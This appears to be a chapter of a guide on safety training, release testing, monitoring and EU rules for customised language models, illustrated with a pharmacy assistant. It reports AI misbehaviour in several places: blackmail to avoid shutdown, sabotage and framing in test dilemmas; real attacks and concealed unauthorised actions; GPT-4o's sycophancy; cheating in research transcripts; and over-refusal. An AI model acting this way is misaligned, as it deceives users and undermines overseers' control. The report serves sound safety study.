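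**Wasted tokens.** Training made Bolt ignore 93 per cent of planted instructions that would waste tokens, up from 47 per cent. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) also reports that the cost of running the model fell by more than 70 per cent. Another company's saving would depend on how much unnecessary text its model writes.

**Overreliance** means trusting a model's answer more than it deserves. Scale AI tested whether Lightning pointed out that a question lacked a necessary fact. Lightning did so 86 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 37 per cent with it off. These figures compare two settings of the model, so they do not measure the effect of training. Scale AI says more training would aim to close this gap.

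Scale AI sells this kind of training as a service, so it benefits from good results. It also created FORTRESS and the prompts for the supervised stage, and a model may do better on a company's test after training on that company's prompts. Private prompts on the leaderboard stop a model from memorising the test questions, but the training and test prompts may still share a style. The profiling result is more convincing on this point because it includes areas absent from training, though Scale AI wrote those questions too. A customer considering the service should ask for a retest on questions written by someone else.

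### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Paired tests consist of one request the model should answer and one it should decline. Some requests, which OpenAI calls dual-use, fit neither category. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration, doing a school project or building explosives.

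In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) showed that a model that must either answer or refuse can handle these requests badly. They gave OpenAI's o3 model two differently worded requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to". The information was equally dangerous in both cases, but o3 had learned to judge the user's apparent intent.

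Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to judge its own answer. It has two stages.

1. **Supervised training.** The software adds the written safety policy to a prompt, and a model reasons about the policy before answering. A judge model discards unsafe answers. Training then uses the prompt without the policy, so that the model learns to apply the rules from memory. The model can answer directly, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline and suggest something useful.
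2. **Reinforcement learning.** Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and the software multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can score highly for helpfulness without doing what the user asked, for instance by explaining the refusal and offering a safe alternative. Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy assistant what happens if someone takes too many sleeping tablets. The scores below are invented.

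| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States how many tablets would kill an adult | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Describes the effects of increasing doses in detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gives the leaflet's maximum, explains that an overdose needs urgent help and gives the emergency number | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |

Ordinary refusal training might reward the second answer as much as the fourth. This formula gives a clearly higher score to the fourth, which is also closest to the chain's specification.

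The formula has a weakness in high-stakes uses because the reward never falls below zero, so a lethal answer scores no worse than a useless one. Suppose one style of answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and is perfectly safe nine times out of ten, but severely violates the policy the tenth time. Its average reward is 0.81, higher than the always-safe answer's 0.7. A pharmacy that used this method would need to add a negative score for severe violations.

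Yuan and colleagues tested the method in two comparisons. The first was a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training. The second, between o3 and GPT-5, was more realistic but less informative about the cause of any difference, because those models differ in many ways. Automatic graders scored answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled comparison, the new training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on harmless and openly malicious ones. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

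Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a scale of 1 to 4 in the controlled comparison. This is partly a result of the scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest mark and safety advice gets the next one up. Better evidence comes from human reviewers, who compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts using their own idea of what is safe instead of OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful |
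|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled | Safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| Released models | Refusal (o3) | 85% | 32% |
| Released models | Safe-completion (GPT-5) | 90% | 56% |

The new method also made the remaining failures less serious. On 620 biology prompts for which a full answer could be dangerous, 42.7 per cent of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's.

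If safety is measured by refusal rate, this kind of training could appear to make a model less safe. A model that used to refuse a question about car theft may now give a general overview of well-known methods, and OpenAI's policy permits that answer.

Few customisers can run reinforcement learning with two reward models, but the rest can use the same idea in supervised training. The chain's pharmacists could write answers that give the safe part of what the customer wants, then compare an assistant trained on those answers with one trained on plain refusals.

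### Training on the test

Much of OpenAI's evidence comes from the kinds of requests its training was meant to handle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines whether safety training at Anthropic also changed behaviour in very different situations. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which an AI assistant can do something seriously wrong to achieve its goal. In one, the assistant reads company emails and learns that the company is about to shut it down and that the employee responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing in 22 per cent of cases on average.

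The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well. The researchers compared this with several alternatives.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the harmful choice avoided | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasons in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
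| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on roughly 10,000 examples of good behaviour had surprisingly little effect when the examples showed only the right action. To generate answers that also gave reasons, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt encouraging careful ethical thought, then removed it before training. Both sets showed the same actions, so the explanations seem to account for most of the difference in their effects.

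The advice data looks least like the test. A user describes a problem, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and the assistant discusses it, with no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. Training on this set still matched the best result with 28 times less data. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent.

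Kutasov and colleagues also ran automated audits, which look for bad behaviour in a much wider range of situations. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, but the model trained on advice did better. Anthropic's released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the same problem. Anthropic had trained it on artificial dilemmas, and it almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with updated methods.

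Training on a test can therefore leave an evaluator worse off, because the score improves while the underlying fault remains and the test no longer detects it. The researchers still consider direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick. For the pharmacy chain, that would include a wrong dose for one particular medicine, but not a general tendency to guess doses.

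### Teaching principles through documents

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out how the model should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues used models to generate articles about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. They then continued training a pretrained model on this text before teaching it to hold conversations. With a large, carefully made set of these articles and stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

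The model learned the constitution's contents better from articles than from the same information in questions and answers. The researchers suggest that a model trained to answer questions about things it does not know may also learn that assistants make things up. This fits the earlier finding that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model more likely to state falsehoods.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that such documents affect what a model learns later. They trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents described.

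The improvement from the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that training also aimed to make the models less harmful, so the experiment does not show that the improvement would last through fine-tuning on a company's stock enquiries.

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the assistant in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that a model falls back on habits from pretraining when it no longer identifies with its trained character. Companies often rename the assistant, so they should use the new name in every safety test.

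Most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations, which the researchers think largely explains its behaviour as an agent. They also found that behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster when they added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts to the training conversations, even though the assistant never needed the tools. If the pharmacy assistant can place orders, some of its safety examples should include the ordering tool.

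### Conflicting evidence from Anthropic

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also reports that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions.

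This judgement comes from a statement of research priorities, and no single experiment supports it. It still deserves considerable weight, because by then Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in every production model since Opus 4.5. A method can generalise better than its alternatives, as advice and principles did, and still leave the model's behaviour unchanged in many situations. Kutasov and colleagues warned that their tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

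Other results from Anthropic are more encouraging. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 search for training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, Claude proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, tested it on several public benchmarks and tried again. The measure of success was

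share of the safety gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model scores 60 out of 100 before training and 94 after, the training has closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the fault. By the same measure, Scale AI's training closed about 55 per cent on profiling and 41 per cent on FORTRESS.

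The methods also worked on benchmarks that Claude had not seen during the search, in simulated conversations of several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the faults were narrower than those in real products, that the researchers checked only a limited set of other abilities for damage, and that they did not test whether the gains would last through extensive training on other tasks. A monitoring model also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 research transcripts.

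These findings are compatible with Lindsey's because they concern generalisation to situations more similar to the training data. A model that learns not to deceive on three benchmarks may well do better on a fourth benchmark for deception, which is much easier than behaving well in a situation nobody thought to describe.

### Tests at different distances from the training data

Suppose the pharmacy chain trains its assistant on 50 requests about overdoses, paired with safe answers that explain their reasons. A single retest cannot show how far the safer behaviour generalises, so the chain needs tests that differ from the training data by varying amounts.

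| Distance | Example | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject, new wording | An overdose question in a customer's own slang | The assistant learned particular phrases |
| New subject | A request to change a prescription, if the training examples left these out | It learned about overdoses only |
| New setting | The same dangerous request late in a long conversation, with the ordering tool available | The lesson applies only to short exchanges |
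| Outside test | Questions that neither the chain nor its training supplier wrote | The chain's own tests share the blind spots of its training data |

For the last row, the chain could use DistressBench, a public test that Scale AI wrote with clinicians to measure how models respond to people in crisis. If Scale AI had also supplied the training, the chain should choose a test from someone else.

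Each row also needs matching harmless questions, as in the chain's other paired tests. If the assistant fails on a new subject, the chain can add those questions to the training data, but it then has to write new test questions on a subject that is not in that data.

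## Release, monitoring and legal responsibility

After testing, somebody has to decide whether customers may use the model. The pharmacy chain wrote down its conditions for release before training, so it can check the test results against them. Its responsibility continues after release, because customers will ask questions the tests didn't cover and the chain will keep changing the assistant.

### The release gate

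A release gate sets a separate threshold for each aim, so that a gain on one cannot make up for a loss on another. It compares the customised model with the original on the same questions and includes time for people to try the model freely. It also names the person who decides whether to release the model and requires a tested way to restore the previous version.

Suppose the chain's assistant produces the following invented results.

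| Measure | Original | Customised | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and opening-hours questions answered correctly | 71% | 93% | At least 90% | Pass |
| Leaflet questions turned away | 6% | 2% | No more than 5% | Pass |
| Answers giving a dose above the leaflet's maximum | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 | None | Pass |
| Dangerous requests declined | 90% | 84% | Whole interval within a 3-point fall | Fail |
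| Answers agreeing with a customer's wrong dose | 4% | 11% | No more than 5% | Fail |

The assistant scores 22 points higher on its main task and refuses fewer leaflet questions, but it fails two of the checks in the release gate. Both failures suggest it has become more inclined to go along with the customer.

A small test will also block some sound models. Suppose training has not changed safety, and the two versions differ by chance on 20 of 440 dangerous requests. The interval is then about ±2 points, so the model passes only if the measured fall in safety is below 1 point. About one unchanged model in six would fail. With 1,760 requests, the interval shrinks to about ±1 point and almost every unchanged model passes. If the chain retrains after a failure, it should test with new questions, because training runs vary and a retrained model may eventually pass the same test by luck.

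For the human testing, five pharmacists could each spend half a day with both versions, without knowing which is which. They should write down anything that bothers them before they see the scores. The pharmacist responsible for advice then decides whether to release the model, and may reject one that passed every test but may not release one that failed. Otherwise, pressure to meet a launch date could lead to any threshold being overridden.

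To restore the previous version, the chain needs everything that shaped that version's answers, including the weights or LoRA file, system prompt, chat template, documents and filter settings. It should practise switching back before release. If it uses a hosted model, it also needs to know how long the provider will keep the old version running.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

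OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals together, which score qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

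As a simplified example, suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.95 on user ratings.

| Weight on main signal and user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The scores for each answer stay the same, but the new weights make flattery the better-rewarded behaviour.

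OpenAI first attributed the sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on its developer forum. Three days later, it gave a fuller account that listed several possible causes, which it called an early assessment. User ratings are therefore a likely cause, but OpenAI has not shown how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's automatic evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly identified sycophancy during this hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

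Sycophancy did not block the release because OpenAI had no test for it in the release process, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's written specification discouraged sycophancy. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch.

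OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward used. A model trained to win users' immediate approval is likely to do well on a test that measures it, whether or not its answers are good for them.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see problems in the model's behaviour, and late that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change limited the harm in the meantime, and a customiser could prepare a similar emergency prompt in advance.

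OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early, improve its evaluations, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

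OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. Wang and colleagues' PRISK results from August 2026 suggest that personal information in the prompt can make many models more sycophantic.

The pharmacy chain should test any concern a tester raises before deciding. For example, if a pharmacist thinks the assistant agrees too quickly, the chain can write 50 questions that each contain a wrong belief and compare how both versions answer them.

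### Filters, access limits and human review

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, argue that risk depends on the whole application as well as the model's weights. The same output may be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an assistant that can alter a database. Safeguards around the model can therefore reduce harm even when the model fails.

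**Filters** check what users send and what the model returns. Fine-tuning the assistant does not change the weights of a separate filter, so the filter can still catch some of the requests that the assistant has stopped declining. Suppose the assistant fulfils 16 per cent of dangerous requests and an output filter misses 20 per cent of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, harmful answers reach the user for 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2 per cent of dangerous requests. But slang or an unfamiliar language may cause both to fail on the same request. If the filter misses 70 per cent of the harmful answers this assistant gives, the rate rises to 11.2 per cent.

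Filters also block harmless messages. If the chain receives 20 dangerous messages and 9,980 harmless ones a month, an input filter that catches 80 per cent of the dangerous messages and blocks 1 per cent of the harmless ones will stop 16 dangerous messages and about 100 harmless ones. The chain should therefore direct anyone whose message is blocked to a pharmacist or an emergency number instead of showing an error page.

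Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that filters based only on words are fragile, because changing the spelling, script or language can get text past the filter without changing its meaning. A filter for harmful content will also miss a polite answer with the wrong dose. The chain could add a program that finds any dose in an answer and compares it with the leaflet. This would catch "ten tablets a day" but might miss "another two won't hurt".

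**Access limits** restrict what the assistant can read and do. The ordering system could let it check stock and draft an order, but not change a prescription. That limit holds whatever the model writes, whereas an instruction in the system prompt works only if the model follows it. Limiting the number of requests per customer also reduces abuse and cost. Access limits don't prevent bad advice, because the assistant needs no special permission to give it.

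**Human review** suits actions with serious consequences, such as sending an order for a controlled medicine. A pharmacist can notice a problem that no filter covers, but reviewing 300 answers a day at one minute each would take five hours. Reviewers may also start approving answers out of habit if nearly all of them are correct. The chain could occasionally insert a known error to check whether its reviewers are still reading carefully.

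*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds a model's weights can easily disable external safeguards. The pharmacy chain's customers have access only to the finished assistant, so they cannot switch off its filters. If the chain published its customised weights, other users could remove the filters, and the chain would have no reliable way to recall the copies.

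### Monitoring and retesting

An assistant can get worse without any change to its weights. Afdideh and colleagues describe several kinds of drift, which the pharmacy example can illustrate.

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the questions. In winter, more customers ask about combining cold remedies, though the right answers stay the same.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the right answer, such as a lower maximum dose in a revised leaflet.
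- **Prompt drift** is a change in how people use the assistant. Customers who began with short stock enquiries may start to describe their symptoms at length.
- **Alignment drift** happens when safety or cultural standards change and the model does not.

Software can often detect new kinds of question, but finding answers that have become wrong takes more work because somebody usually has to supply the right ones.

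A small random sample of conversations will usually miss rare failures. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a serious error, a pharmacist who reads 200 a month has only an 18 per cent chance of seeing one. The pharmacist would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance. The chain should therefore concentrate on conversations that involve doses, lead to complaints or are passed to a pharmacist, and add a smaller random sample. Complaints alone are not enough, because a customer may be pleased with a flattering answer. The logs will contain health information, so the chain should limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

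The chain should also run a fixed set of private questions every week, even when it has changed nothing itself, because a hosted provider may have altered its service or the search software may have stopped finding a leaflet.

Some changes require a new pass through the release gate.

| Change | Why earlier results no longer apply | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| New training data | It can weaken refusals or undo an earlier repair | The whole gate |
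| New base model | It knows different facts and has different weaknesses | The whole gate, with a new baseline |
| Merging models | The combined weights may lose safe behaviour that each model had | The whole gate, against every model in the merge |
| Compression | Storing weights less precisely can change answers | The whole gate, on the compressed file |
| New system prompt or chat template | It can cause over-refusal or weaken refusals | Safety, paired and truthfulness tests |
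| New documents for retrieval | They may contain dangerous or contradictory information | Dangerous requests and affected leaflet questions, with search on |

Each comparison should include both the original model and the version now in use. If the chain compared each update only with the previous version, five updates could each lose 3 points and still pass, leaving the assistant 15 points less safe. When the base model changes, the chain should keep the old scores as a minimum, because a less safe base would otherwise lower the standard.

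The chain should decide in advance which failures require immediate action. If the model recommends even one dose above the leaflet's maximum, the chain might switch off dosing answers and send those questions to pharmacists. A rise in unnecessary refusals could wait for the next update.

### The one-third rule in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI systems built on them. A model provider must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one.

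Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk specific to the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU market. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

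A common estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1 × 10⁸) = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

The threshold is almost 80,000 times higher, and the pharmacy chain's 500 exchanges are far below it. To reach the threshold, a company would have to train the model on about 8 trillion tokens, more than twice the size of the Dolma pretraining dataset.

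If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is classed as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. A company would reach the lower threshold by training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion tokens, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

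A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its changes and the data it used for them. If the original model carries systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and take on the extra duties for such models, including assessing and reducing the risks. When a company fine-tunes through a hosted service, who counts as having modified the model may depend on who controls the weights.

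The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* show how the Commission intends to enforce the EU AI Act. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the guidelines, the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026.

### Whether computation tracks risk

The Commission chose computation as its measure because companies can estimate it fairly easily, though it calls computation an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. A modification that uses a lot of computation has probably also used a lot of data, which is a reason to require a copyright policy and a data summary. Because the threshold is high, small companies also avoid a burden that would discourage them from adapting models.

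Computation is a poor measure of safety, though. Afdideh and colleagues cite Hacker and Holweg's argument that the threshold may miss techniques such as editing a model's knowledge or steering its activations, which can change behaviour substantially with very little computation. Seth and colleagues' experiments support this objection. One pass through a harmless code dataset removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals, and a badly tuned weight repair, which takes only seconds, did similar damage to a clinical assistant. Conversely, a company could use enormous computation to teach a model a new language without making it more dangerous.

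The one-third rule is therefore a reasonable way to decide who must document a new model, but falling below the threshold is not evidence that a model is safe. The broader wording about capabilities and systemic risk leaves some room to cover a powerful change made with little computation. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they pass the one-third threshold.

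A company that falls below the threshold still has other duties. A business that builds a model into a product and sells it in the EU may be the provider of that AI system, with its own obligations under the Act. The guidelines do not cover liability or other EU laws, so the pharmacy chain is still answerable under the rules on medicines, data protection and consumer protection that apply to it.

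### Changes to the AI Act in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, including some medical devices. Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant would probably fall into the first group. An assistant that repeats leaflets probably falls into neither group, but one that calculates doses for individual patients might count as a medical device and need a legal assessment.

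High-risk systems on the market before those dates generally come under the new rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that retrains an older system therefore has to consider whether the update creates new legal duties.

The amendment also helps some customisers obtain information. Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk system by substantially modifying one, or by changing another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The first provider must then cooperate with the new one, which includes, where relevant, supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. A first provider that fails to cooperate can be fined. The duty does not apply if the first provider has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, so a customiser should read the terms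 before choosing a system.

Providers of high-risk systems must also have a plan for monitoring them after release. The Commission is due to publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027.

Since 2 December 2026, a regulation has banned companies from marketing systems that foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the systems have adequate safeguards. Its examples of safeguards include refusal training, content filters and ways to detect and report abuse. Providers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report after launch.

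### NIST's voluntary profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general AI Risk Management Framework. Both are voluntary. The profile describes 12 risks, including false statements presented with confidence, harmful bias, loss of privacy and problems with components from other suppliers. It suggests actions under the framework's four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

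Customisers can use the profile to find risks missing from their specifications. The profile does not set pass marks, so it cannot replace a release gate. The broader framework supports continued testing after release. According to Afdideh and colleagues, it treats failure to monitor for drift as a threat to safety and reliability.

### What developers of open-weight models leave untested

Customisers of open-weight models depend partly on what the original developer tested. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez et al., 2026), a RAND review, covers 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the review's criteria, and most met none.

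The criteria describe "proportional evaluation", meaning tests suited to the particular risks of open weights. Paskov and colleagues argue that existing practice mostly assumes a closed model, which its developer still controls after release. Tests of the original model with its usual protections therefore miss much of what may happen to an open model.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) tells developers to consider the versions of a model that others might create, including fine-tuned, merged and compressed ones. It recommends giving auditors full access to the weights and measuring the worst results that modification could produce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that such testing is uncommon and that researchers still do not know how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

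The RAND result counts what developers reported or did. It does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous, but it does mean that a customiser will often find no evidence from the developer about how a model behaves after modification. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* names OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model its authors knew of whose developer had reported testing deliberately harmful fine-tuning before release. Those tests examined how dangerous someone could make the model on purpose, so a pharmacy could not use them to predict how many refusals its model would lose after training on stock enquiries.
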